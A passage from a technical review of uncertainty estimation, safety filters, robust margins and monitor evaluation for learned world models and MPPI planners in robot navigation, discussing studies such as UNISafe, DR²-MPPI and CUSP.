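| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
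| 1 | 30% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| 5 | 34% | 1% | 11% | 14% |

The rise from 26% to 34% is much less certain than the falls. If the two sets of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size about 8% of the time. Using the same layouts should make the comparison more precise, but Wang's reported significance test compares the penalty with the collision predictor, not with no penalty. The results clearly show that the penalty did not help, and suggest that it did harm.

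Wang's explanation is that uncertainty and danger were in different places. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data. Obstacles the robot had already observed were fairly predictable, so disagreement near them was often low. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, which caused most of the danger. A robot that avoids uncertainty may therefore leave an open area for a narrow gap between obstacles whose positions it can predict well.

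The lidar cost helped so much partly because it supplied the collision avoidance that the planner lacked. With λ = 0, nothing in the planner's cost refers to obstacles. Nav2 and FlowMPPI already penalize collisions heavily, so adding a disagreement penalty to either one might not have the same result.

The test also didn't involve distribution shift. Wang describes no change in the arena, the sensors or the robot's motion between training and testing, although the planner may have chosen routes that were rare in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement is a poor measure of collision risk in this arena, but not how well it detects unfamiliar conditions, which is its intended use.

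Wang limits the conclusion to partially observable tasks in which costs change abruptly, as at the edge of an obstacle. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to behave more sensibly in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. The main experiment used lidar, and Wang lists camera-based perception as untested.

A more accurate world model didn't solve the problem either. Wang compared four models with no risk term. The ensemble predicted better than two of the others but had the highest collision rate, at 38%. The other three had collision rates of 12% to 18% and earned statistically equivalent rewards, although the least accurate had twice the prediction error of the most accurate. Wang suggests that much of the error was the same for every candidate action sequence, so it didn't affect their ranking.

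Wang recommends checking any signal against recorded outcomes before using it as a penalty, and suggests a minimum correlation of 0.3 or area under the curve of 0.65. Disagreement fell below both, at 0.108 and 0.60. Designers can also train an ensemble to predict risk directly. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) does this for a robot among pedestrians. Its networks estimate the risk at each candidate waypoint, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about that risk rather than about the robot's next state.

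### Treating unreliable predictions as failures

A weighted penalty lets the planner accept an unreliable prediction if the predicted reward is high enough. UNISafe, the system that Seo and colleagues designed after examples like the jumping car, instead treats a highly uncertain prediction as a failure, in the same category as a collision. It uses a safety filter, a program that checks each action proposed by a planner, policy or human operator and replaces it if necessary. The designers prepare the filter as follows:

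1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions, with labels for visible failures. A network learns a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive in safe states and negative in known failures.
2. They train several more networks to predict the next latent state. Each gives a Gaussian distribution, so it can represent ordinary randomness.
3. They calculate an uncertainty u for each combination of state and action. It is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.
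4. They set a threshold ε by conformal prediction on whole recorded runs, allowing a small share of the steps in each run to exceed it.
5. They combine the known failures and the unreliable predictions into one margin.

The combined margin is:

margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the uncertainty passes the threshold. The subtraction in step 3 keeps ordinary randomness out of the score. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two entropies are equal and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range but in a different place, the averaged prediction is more spread out than the separate ones, and u is large.

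UNISafe then calculates a safety value V for each state. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is:

V(z) = min{margin(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

A state's value is the worst margin the robot will encounter from there even if it acts as safely as possible. For example, a state may have a margin of 0.6, but if the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, the first state's value is also −0.3. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid a failure or an unreliable prediction. During operation, the filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. This is similar to checking recoverability in the Simplex architecture, but the filter is also meant to keep the robot where its model is reliable.

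Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car moving at 1 m/s. They trained it on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden areas. It classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94%. A version that scored only how common the predicted state was in the training data reached 77% and detected just 56% of the unsafe states, because bad predictions often resembled common states. Scoring the state and action together raised the balanced accuracy to 92%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that UNISafe detected from 95% to 43%.

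In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per method.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

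Making the filter account for uncertainty cut failures from 30% to 20%. Using plain ensemble variance as the uncertainty measure reduced them slightly further but prevented many trials from finishing. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer ended in failure with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known failures.

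The conformal threshold doesn't guarantee that the whole filter is safe. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it operates. UNISafe can therefore stop a robot from driving itself into unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't offer that protection when conditions change around the robot.

A filter can also fail because the encoder has discarded information it needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, so the filter cannot tell them apart. For example, if the encoder loses a thin chain across a path, no later calculation can recover it. In a visual navigation task, the paper compares training a safety classifier on top of a finished world model, including safety labels in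 the model's own training, and using a separate encoder for safety. Researchers have also begun to try such filters on walking robots. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with the filter running on an external graphics processor.

### Uncertainty over long rollouts

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement often doesn't stay high when a rollout goes wrong, although penalties and filters both assume that it does. They studied the recurrent state space model (RSSM), the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of learning methods. They trained it on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and running on two legs, and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. They then ran 50-step rollouts from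 familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's under the same actions.

Errors accumulated in both groups, but disagreement didn't rise with them. It stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, while in rollouts from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were still wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift towards states that were common in training. These states also tended to be successful ones, so the model systematically overestimated the rewards. On a similar task, the predictions of an ensemble that predicted physical quantities directly became unstable instead, and its uncertainty stayed high.

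Disagreement would have fallen somewhat anyway, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their extremely high scores, and extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also describe their evidence for the attractor as observations rather than definitive findings, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the model's behaviour. Neither point explains why disagreement did not rise as errors grew when the model started from familiar states.

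This result affects how a planner should combine the scores along a rollout. Suppose disagreement is 1.0 for the first three steps of a 50-step rollout and 0.1 afterwards, because the predictions have drifted back to familiar states. The average is 0.15, only slightly above the 0.1 of an entirely familiar rollout, so a penalty on the average would barely penalize this rollout, even though every prediction after the third step may be wrong. Cutting the rollout off at the first uncertain step would avoid this problem, as does UNISafe's rule of keeping the worst margin along the rollout. Both methods rely on disagreement being informative over a single step, as Berger and colleagues found it to be.

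Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, use an ensemble to limit a planner's reliance on the distant part of a rollout. ELVIS runs MPPI in an RSSM and keeps several groups of samples, so that it doesn't average incompatible plans. Its ensemble consists of critics rather than dynamics networks. At each step of a rollout, ELVIS mixes the critics' average estimate μ of the future reward with the estimate G from continuing the rollout:

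estimate = (1 − w) × μ + w × G

ELVIS computes a score from the critics' average estimate and their disagreement, and lowers the weight w as that score rises. If the critics estimate 10 and the rest of the rollout gives 16, the combined estimate is 15.4 with w = 0.9 and 11.8 with w = 0.3. A lower w gives later steps less weight without changing the number of steps. Because a high estimated reward lowers w even when the critics agree, w doesn't measure uncertainty alone. When the critics disagree, the planner relies more on their average, although the disagreement makes that average less certain.

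ELVIS ranked first or second on each of 14 simulated control tasks when compared with two established methods, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Planning 15 steps ahead worked much better than planning five, and replacing the uncertainty mechanism with fixed weights greatly lowered the average score. Du and colleagues then tested the methods, without further training, on a real robot arm that had to spray sand evenly over a surface while dust obscured its view. With ELVIS, the volume of wasted sand was 6.3% of the volume needed, compared with 25.1% for DreamerV3 and 47.2% for TD-MPC2. These figures come from five trials per method, and ELVIS differs from the other two methods in several ways besides its use of uncertainty. None of the tests measured collisions or involved navigation, so they support ensembles as an aid to long-range planning but provide little evidence about safety.

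### Slippery ground and confident errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe with a change that its designers had excluded. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble's networks had all learned the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) argues more generally that common methods of estimating uncertainty often overlook biases built into the models.

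Cao and Bansal's own filter responds to errors that the robot has actually observed. At each step, it does the following:

1. It encodes the new image and measures the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the model had predicted.
2. It uses the recent distances to set a radius for the next prediction.
3. It searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
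4. If that value is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

Accurate predictions keep the radius small, so the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It aims for a chosen share α of errors to fall outside, and adjusts a working value α_t after each step:

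α_{t+1} = α_t + s(α − miss_t)

Here s is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the last error was outside the radius and 0 if it was inside. A lower α_t gives a larger radius. With α = 0.2 and s = 0.05, as in the paper's experiments, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four hits, which gives the intended miss rate of one in five. Unlike an ordinary conformal threshold, this rule doesn't require exchangeable data.

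The complete filter also caps the radius, using calibration runs that must be exchangeable with the new run. With the settings used for a simulated arm, it guarantees that in at least 95% of runs, the fraction of prediction errors outside the radius is at most 0.3 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. That limit is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee is weak, and it does not cover accidents.

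In the arm simulation, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by changing its time step or giving it old images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures, but its uncertainty repeatedly passed the threshold and the arm often stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than a filter that handled only known failures. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement is more common in this task because it is much more complex than driving.

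They also did 480 runs with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures when the arm jerked the tomato out, which counted as an unfamiliar movement. With old images, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as its best rival. Its main weakness is that, like any monitor based on observed errors, it can respond only after the first error.

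Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured the same problem more precisely. They used DINO-WM, a world model built on a ready-made image encoder, to simulate a small disc pushing a T-shaped block. They trained three dynamics networks and changed the physics partway through each of 200 rollouts. For predictions one step ahead, the table compares each quantity with its value in an otherwise identical rollout without the change.

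| Change | Error in the block's position | Observed latent prediction error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between disc and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell while the errors nearly tripled. A monitor based on disagreement would have flagged 2% of these rollouts, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting.

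They traced the cause to the networks not using the block's past motion. Each network receives the last three images, which show how the block has been moving. When the researchers removed this motion by replacing the two older images with copies of the newest one, the prediction error barely changed, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block moved only while the disc pushed it, so its past motion did little to improve predictions. A slippery floor shows up mainly in that motion, as the block keeps sliding. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help. Training with many levels of friction probably would help, but only with changes in friction.

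The study covers one task, and its networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. The published model also failed to account for the block's motion, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, unlike in the results of Berger and colleagues, where it fell back. It still became less useful, because its rank correlation with error size dropped from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth.

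### What would reconcile the findings

Most of these results make sense if disagreement measures how unusual the model's inputs are. UNISafe worked well when the robot's actions would have taken it outside the training data, as with the car near a forbidden area or the jerked tomato. In Wang's arena, the danger came from obstacles that were already familiar. On the slippery surfaces, the inputs looked normal but led to different outcomes, which is concept shift rather than covariate shift, a distinction Khan and Šiljak also draw.

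This explanation is incomplete. Khan and Šiljak also tried unusual action sequences, which the networks do receive as input. By the tenth step, position errors were 2.6 times as large as usual, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. So even when inputs are unfamiliar, how much disagreement increases depends on the model.

If the explanation is broadly right, a navigating robot needs different signals for different dangers. The planner's cost function should include measured distances to obstacles whether or not the model is uncertain. The planner can use disagreement over the first few steps to rule out actions with no relevant training data, and observed prediction errors to detect changes in the ground or the motors. Neither disagreement nor past errors can warn the robot about ice that looks like ordinary wet pavement before its wheels touch it, so the robot would have to drive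 slowly enough to survive the first slip.

None of these studies tested that combination on a mobile robot. A suitable experiment would start with a planner that penalizes collisions, then add a disagreement penalty, a filter based on observed errors, or both. The robot would drive the same routes with each version under familiar conditions, with only the appearance changed, and with only the grip changed. Comparing collisions and completed routes would show whether disagreement fails as a safety signal in general or only when the inputs look normal.

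## Planning with safety margins instead of an alarm

A monitor helps only if it detects a shift early enough, which it can't do when ice looks like wet pavement. A planner can instead keep enough extra distance from obstacles that a moderately wrong prediction doesn't cause a collision. The designer chooses in advance how much prediction error this margin must cover, and the planner keeps the margin all the time, so it doesn't need to detect unfamiliar conditions.

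Risk-aware versions of MPPI account for some of the uncertainty in prediction by treating the future position of a pedestrian or vehicle as a set of possibilities rather than a single point. RA-MPPI penalizes a rollout according to its CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, and DRA-MPPI estimates the probability of a collision. Both depend on the predictor's estimate of how likely each position is. If the predictor assigns a high probability to a pedestrian continuing to walk straight, even the worst 5% of its predictions may not include a sudden turn.

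### How DR²-MPPI calculates the extra clearance

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR²-MPPI*, extend this approach to predictions that are themselves wrong by a limited amount. In each cycle, their planner works as follows:

1. A motion predictor generates several possible positions for each obstacle at each future time step.
2. For each rollout, the planner calculates how far the robot would fall short of the required clearance from each of these positions. The number is negative if there is room to spare.
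3. It averages the worst 5% of these shortfalls for each obstacle and time step.
4. It adds an extra amount to allow for errors in the predicted distribution.
5. It takes the highest resulting risk at each time step and adds a penalty to the rollout's cost if that risk exceeds a limit.
6. It weights and averages the rollouts as in ordinary MPPI.

The extra amount in step 4 is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The designer chooses a radius ε, and the planner allows for every distribution within ε of the predicted one, a group called the ambiguity set.

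Suppose the predictor gives 20 equally likely positions for a pedestrian, so the worst 5% is the single position closest to the robot. In reality, that position should be 1.88 m closer, and the other 19 are correct. The average movement is 1.88 / 20 = 0.094 m, so a planner with a radius of 0.094 m has to allow for this case. Beklaryan and colleagues prove that no distribution in the set can raise the CVaR by more than this, which gives a simple rule:

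extra clearance = ε / α

α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst, which is 0.05 in the example. The paper uses α for the other 95%, so it divides by 1 − α. The rule takes one division, so the planner doesn't have to search the ambiguity set for every rollout. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) uses a similar set in a different kind of MPC, and there the CVaR constraint contributes most to the computing time.

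The radius can differ between obstacles and time steps. For example, a designer might use 0.005 m for a parked van, which would add 0.1 m of clearance, and 0.04 m for a child's position one second ahead, which would add 0.8 m.

### Tests in a roundabout and in flight

In one simulation, a small vehicle drove through a roundabout among other vehicles that followed recorded paths. It received new observations only every 0.4 seconds and reused its old predictions in between. In the other simulation, a small Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight among two moving drones. The table shows how many of 100 runs included a collision and the average planning time.

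| Planner | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: time | Drones: collisions | Drones: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 100 | 18.9 ms | 100 | 11.5 ms |
| DRA-MPPI | 24 | 65.2 ms | 95 | 14.1 ms |
| RA-MPPI | 52 | 18.8 ms | 47 | 11.4 ms |
| RA-MPPI with fixed extra clearance | 0 | 19.3 ms | 2 | 11.4 ms |
| DR²-MPPI with zero radius | 67 | 18.7 ms | 37 | 11.6 ms |
| DR²-MPPI | 0 | 19.2 ms | 1 | 11.7 ms |

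The extra clearance (1.88 m in the roundabout and 3 cm for the drones) explains nearly all of the improvement, since RA-MPPI with the same fixed clearance did about as well. However, DR²-MPPI completed the roundabout at a lower average task cost, 7.29 against 9.95. Both planners had the same clearance, so this advantage comes from how DR²-MPPI penalizes risk along a rollout, not from the Wasserstein set. The penalty still allows the vehicle to enter the margin, and its closest approach to another vehicle averaged 0.77 m, well inside it.

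Beklaryan and colleagues used a constant radius in each scenario. They chose it by trying many values in the same scenario, then did the 100 comparison runs separately. The results therefore show that the margin covered the kind of error they tuned it for, not that it would cover a new kind. They state that the tests provide no probabilistic safety guarantee.

Two real drones also flew in opposite directions around a figure of eight, with five runs per planner. DR²-MPPI had no collisions, but there were collisions in three runs when its radius was set to zero and in four runs with plain MPPI. Five runs are too few to show how much the radius helped. The clearance in these flights was 17 cm, nearly six times the clearance in simulation. The real flights also included disturbances that the predictor did not model, such as the air pushed down by a drone passing overhead.

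### Choosing the radius from data

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate the radius of the Wasserstein set from recorded runs. To their knowledge, every earlier sampling-based planner with such sets treats the radius as a tuning parameter. Their planner grows a tree of possible paths and accepts a path only if the probability of avoiding obstacles stays above a chosen limit at every time step. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It assumes that the robot's motion is linear or that a controller can make it linear, and that the disturbances stay within known bounds.

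It also assumes that the recorded runs come from the conditions in which the robot will operate. The radius covers the error from having too few examples, so it shrinks as the data grow. A robot with thousands of recorded runs on dry pavement would get a small margin and use the same margin on ice. To cover a later shift, the designer has to add an allowance for changes that the data don't contain. Beklaryan and colleagues suggest a related sum for obstacle predictions, with one part for limited samples and another for the predictor's errors on held-out data.

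### Margins that follow the conditions

A planner can also adjust its margins while the robot drives. Two methods published in 2026 do this with optimizers that treat collision avoidance as a constraint, rather than with MPPI.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the robot can observe a sign of how conditions have changed, such as traffic density. The tests use the average sideways speed of the moving obstacles. Given the observed value, a generative network trained on data from several conditions produces artificial prediction errors. The planner uses conformal prediction to turn these errors into a region around each predicted position, then enlarges the regions to allow for differences between the artificial and real errors.

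With the paper's settings, the method guarantees that the robot avoids collisions for the whole run with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the allowance for the mismatch is large enough and the optimizer finds a valid plan at every step. Estimating the mismatch requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones. The method also fails to adapt if the shift doesn't affect the observed quantity. For example, sideways speed wouldn't reveal that pedestrians had started to stop more abruptly.

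Rahaman and colleagues simulated a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles under ten sets of conditions and kept five of them out of the network's training data. The enlarged regions kept the robot almost perfectly safe in all ten. Regions calibrated once, on the original conditions, led to frequent violations when the robot planned only at the start. Replanning prevented many of these collisions, even though the obstacles still left their predicted regions. Four of the five new conditions lay between conditions in the training data, so the test provides little evidence about larger shifts. Planning took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, compared with 42 milliseconds without them.

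Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, deal with errors in the learned model of the robot's own motion. Their method, CP-SLS-MPC, calculates a separate error bound for each planned state and action. It starts from the model's errors on calibration examples and gives more weight to nearby ones:

weight = ρ^distance

With ρ = 0.5, an example one unit away from the planned point counts half as much as one at that point, and an example two units away counts a quarter as much. The method also reserves a weight of 1 for the error at the planned point, which is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. Far from the data, the examples' weights shrink, so the reserved weight makes up more of the total and the bound grows. At the paper's target error rate of 0.1/15 per step, the bound is finite only if the examples' weights add up to at least 149.

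The planner then calculates how these errors could build up under feedback control and keeps the resulting tube of possible paths clear of obstacles. After each action, it adds the observed error to the calibration examples. In one test, the errors in a new area exceeded their bounds at first, then gradually came back within them as the car collected data. This took longer when the planner started with more old examples, which outweighed the new ones.

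The guarantee allows a 10% chance of failure over a 15-step plan, plus a further allowance for differences between the calibration examples and the robot's actual conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues limit this further allowance by assuming that the error distribution changes gradually between neighbouring states and actions. The edge of a sheet of ice would break that assumption. The guarantee also weakens each time the robot replans, because the allowed chances of failure add up. At 0.1/15 per step, the total reaches 100% after 150 steps, even if conditions match the calibration examples.

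In ten runs where a simulated car had to cross an area absent from its training data, CP-SLS-MPC never failed, a version with bounds of a fixed shape failed once, and MPC without margins failed twice. A simulated quadcopter succeeded in eight of ten runs with CP-SLS-MPC, compared with four without margins. Both vehicles did better with margins, although the samples are small. The margins raised the computing time per step from 54 to 130 milliseconds for the car and from 63 to 222 for the quadcopter.

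MPPI can adjust its margins too. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that keeps a set of guesses about a physical quantity, such as the length of a drone's hanging load, and updates the set from the drone's motion. The planner simulates each plan under many guesses and prepares a cautious backup alongside the main plan. A 95% safety target requires at least 19 guesses, and with exactly 19, a plan must be safe under all of them. The drone flies cautiously at first and takes shortcuts once the estimate of the load improves. The safety guarantee depends on how well the guesses represent the real uncertainty.

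### Margins compared with alarms

A fixed margin needs no detection and causes no switching delay, so it can protect the robot from undetected ice. At 1.5 m/s, ice adds just under 1 m to the robot's stopping distance, which a 1 m margin covers. Margins also suit small shifts that may never trigger an alarm, such as pedestrians who walk slightly faster than those in the training data.

The drawback is that the robot keeps its distance even when its predictions are accurate. With the roundabout margin of 1.88 m on each side, a robot 0.3 m wide would need a gap of about 4 m to pass between two people without a penalty. If the planner treats the margin as a strict constraint, it may find no valid plan. DR²-MPPI avoids this problem by using a penalty instead. With a monitor, the robot drives normally in familiar conditions, apart from false alarms, but it has no extra protection if the monitor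 misses a shift.

Contreras and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, although their system, SODA-MPC, doesn't use MPPI. They compared SODA-MPC, which switches to avoiding everywhere a pedestrian could go, with two methods that use margins without an alarm. SPDE adds a conformal buffer around the pedestrian's predicted position, and MARC calibrates the set of places the pedestrian could reach. When pedestrians behaved normally, the car got past in six of ten runs with SPDE, the same as with SODA-MPC. When the pedestrian ran at the car, SPDE failed to prevent collisions because its buffer reflected errors in predicting ordinary walking. MARC avoided collisions but was about as cautious as always avoiding the full reachable set.

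The alarm did better in the comparison partly because nobody had enlarged SPDE's buffer to allow for a shift. A larger buffer would probably not have worked well. A pedestrian expected to cross at 1.1 m/s who instead runs towards the car at 4.5 m/s is about 4.6 m from the predicted position after one second. A buffer that large around each pedestrian would block most of the 7.2 m road, even when pedestrians behave normally. The buffer might have compared better if the change in behaviour had been smaller or more gradual.

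The main tests of DR²-MPPI and of the two methods that adjust their margins with optimizers compare these methods only with planners that have no alarm. None of these studies compares an OOD alarm with a margin sized for distribution shift in the same MPPI planner, so they don't show which works better.

### Using both

An alarm can reduce the safety margin the robot needs. SODA-MPC detected the running pedestrian after roughly half a second, when the prediction would have been about 2.3 m wrong. A margin that covers only the time before the alarm could therefore be much smaller than one that covers the whole planning horizon, as long as the fallback can keep the robot safe after the alarm.

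*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines adjustable safety margins with a fallback for robots in crowds. The system widens its margins after large prediction errors and narrows them after small ones. The planner penalises margin violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a plan to propose. A separate check then tests whether the plan keeps the full margin from every pedestrian. If it doesn't, the system tries simpler manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no verified action. The fallback starts only when a plan leaves too little room, so the robot can ignore an unfamiliar pedestrian who is far away.

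The guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to pedestrians over a long period, rather than the chance of a collision on one trip. The limit rises with every step on which the robot misses a pedestrian or has no verified action, so it could become very loose in a dense crowd. The margin also grows with the crowd, because the system combines the prediction errors for all pedestrians into one number. If the predictions for 20 people are each wrong by 0.2 m, the combined error is √20 × 0.2 ≈ 0.89 m, and the robot would need about that much extra distance from each person.

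*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) combines worst-case planning with a backup controller. The robot follows the main plan only as long as the method can verify that switching to the backup afterwards keeps the risk acceptable under the worst noise distribution in the set. This guarantee has no time limit if the backup controller is suitable, but otherwise covers only the planning horizon.

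A safeguard can also run all the time without predicting how anyone will move. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) checks at every step whether a four-legged robot could still stop without hitting anything its laser scanner detects, and corrects the command if it couldn't. The robot's success rate was 61.4% in a simulated environment very different from those used in training, and 73.3% and 76.7% on two real courses. This kind of check can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but the robot still has to find a way around it.

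## How the safety of the combined system is tested

Monitors, penalties, fallbacks and margins all aim to prevent accidents, but many studies measure something else, such as how well a detector recognizes altered recordings. A full test of a monitored robot covers:

- detection: how often the monitor flags unfamiliar conditions in recorded data, how often it gives false alarms, and how long it takes;
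- driving: how often the robot collides, completes its trip or needs human help when the whole system is in control, and how long its trips take;
- the link between them: whether alarms come before failures that would otherwise have happened.

Safety depends on how the system responds to alarms as well as on how reliably it detects danger. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 delivery trips would end in a collision, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90 of them. If half of these alarms come early enough, and the fallback controller then avoids the collision four times out of five, the system prevents 36 collisions. False alarms on 5% of the other 900 trips would also hand control to the fallback 45 times, adding three collisions if it caused one in every 15 such cases. Overall, a monitor with a 90% detection rate would reduce collisions only from 100 to 67. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review,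 accordingly treats detection without a timely response as evidence that a system can diagnose danger, but not that it can protect against it.

### When a clock beats the monitor

Even a detection rate can mislead, because it depends on when the test runs end. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-tested FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues that checks for unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. They compared it with a clock that ignores every sensor and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. The table shows balanced accuracy on FIPER's five manipulation tasks.

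| Task | FIPER | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% |
| PushChair | 97% | 100% |

The clock does well because successful runs stop when the robot finishes, while failed runs often continue to the time limit. If successful deliveries take 40 to 60 seconds and failed ones always run for 120, an alarm at 61 seconds separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues confirmed this with 816 new runs of another robot policy, in which changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

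The recommended comparison includes only runs that are still in progress at a chosen time. Because the clock uses only elapsed time, it then treats every run alike and scores 50%. A quarter of the way through the maximum run length, FIPER scored 53% on PushT and 60% on Stacking. The clock never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

In navigation, a collision may end the run early, which would reverse the bias. Safe runs would then last longer, giving the monitor more time to raise false alarms.

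Choosing a detector's settings on the test runs can also inflate its measured performance. When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's window and threshold type on one half of the runs and tested on the other, its time-weighted accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and by 15 on the Pretzel task.

### Whether alarms predict danger

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues warned in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. They recommended judging a monitor by how many of the model's wrong predictions it catches. A similar test for a navigating robot counts the hazards that the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

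In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) tested a wheeled robot at five outdoor sites that were not in the training data. Annotators watched recordings of 142 hazardous events and marked when it became unsafe to continue. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came between that moment and the human intervention. Each monitor had a target of ten false alarms per hour, or about one false alarm per 720 checks at two checks a second.

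Three monitors that use novelty scores caught 21, 24 and 26 of the 142 hazards. CUSP, which learned from human judgments of danger, caught 85. The novelty monitors did best at a site where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the way, but missed most hazards elsewhere, such as side slopes that looked drivable. CUSP's training data included 163 labelled hazards, so the comparison partly shows the value of those labels. Kang and Seo's test didn't let the alarms change the robot's commands, so it doesn't measure whether they would have prevented accidents.

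*RESCUE* measured the value of acting on an alarm by testing robot-arm policies in simulation, where it could restore a saved moment and compare continuing from there with switching to a scripted recovery. It also calculated the cost of stopping and starting again. The monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection and timing. But none of 15 comparisons showed that stopping at their alarms had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. The 90 comparisons overlap, so they aren't independent tests.

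False alarms caused much of the problem. With the main policies, even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor gave them on about 7%. A simplified version of the calculation is:

highest affordable false-alarm rate = (p × d × B) / ((1 − p) × C)

Here p is the share of trips that would fail, d is the share of these that the monitor catches, B is the average benefit of catching one, and C is the average loss from a false alarm. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of failures, each catch saves 10 minutes, and each false alarm wastes 2 minutes. If 10% of trips would fail, the monitor saves time overall as long as it raises false alarms on less than about 44% of the good trips. If only 1% would fail, the limit is about 4%. A monitor that saves time in a test with many failures may therefore waste time in ordinary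 use, when failures are rarer.

### Counting collisions

A robot can reach its goal and still hit obstacles on the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six navigation systems that follow written directions through simulated houses. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs on its main benchmark included contact with an obstacle. The system with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successful runs with contact.

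The simulator's collision rules also changed the results. Many tests let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. When Pham and colleagues made the wall stop the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Under the sliding rule, counting a collision only when the robot stopped moving missed 78–88% of the runs with contact. Their definition of contact is geometric and ignores force, so it includes light brushes that might do no harm.

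Real-world trials need equally clear definitions. *PixelNav* (2025) separates collisions with obstacles the camera can see from collisions with obstacles that have left its view, as when the robot's rear clips a corner. It doesn't count freezing in front of an obstacle as a collision, even though a person then has to intervene. A report that gives only collisions would therefore make a robot that often freezes look safe.

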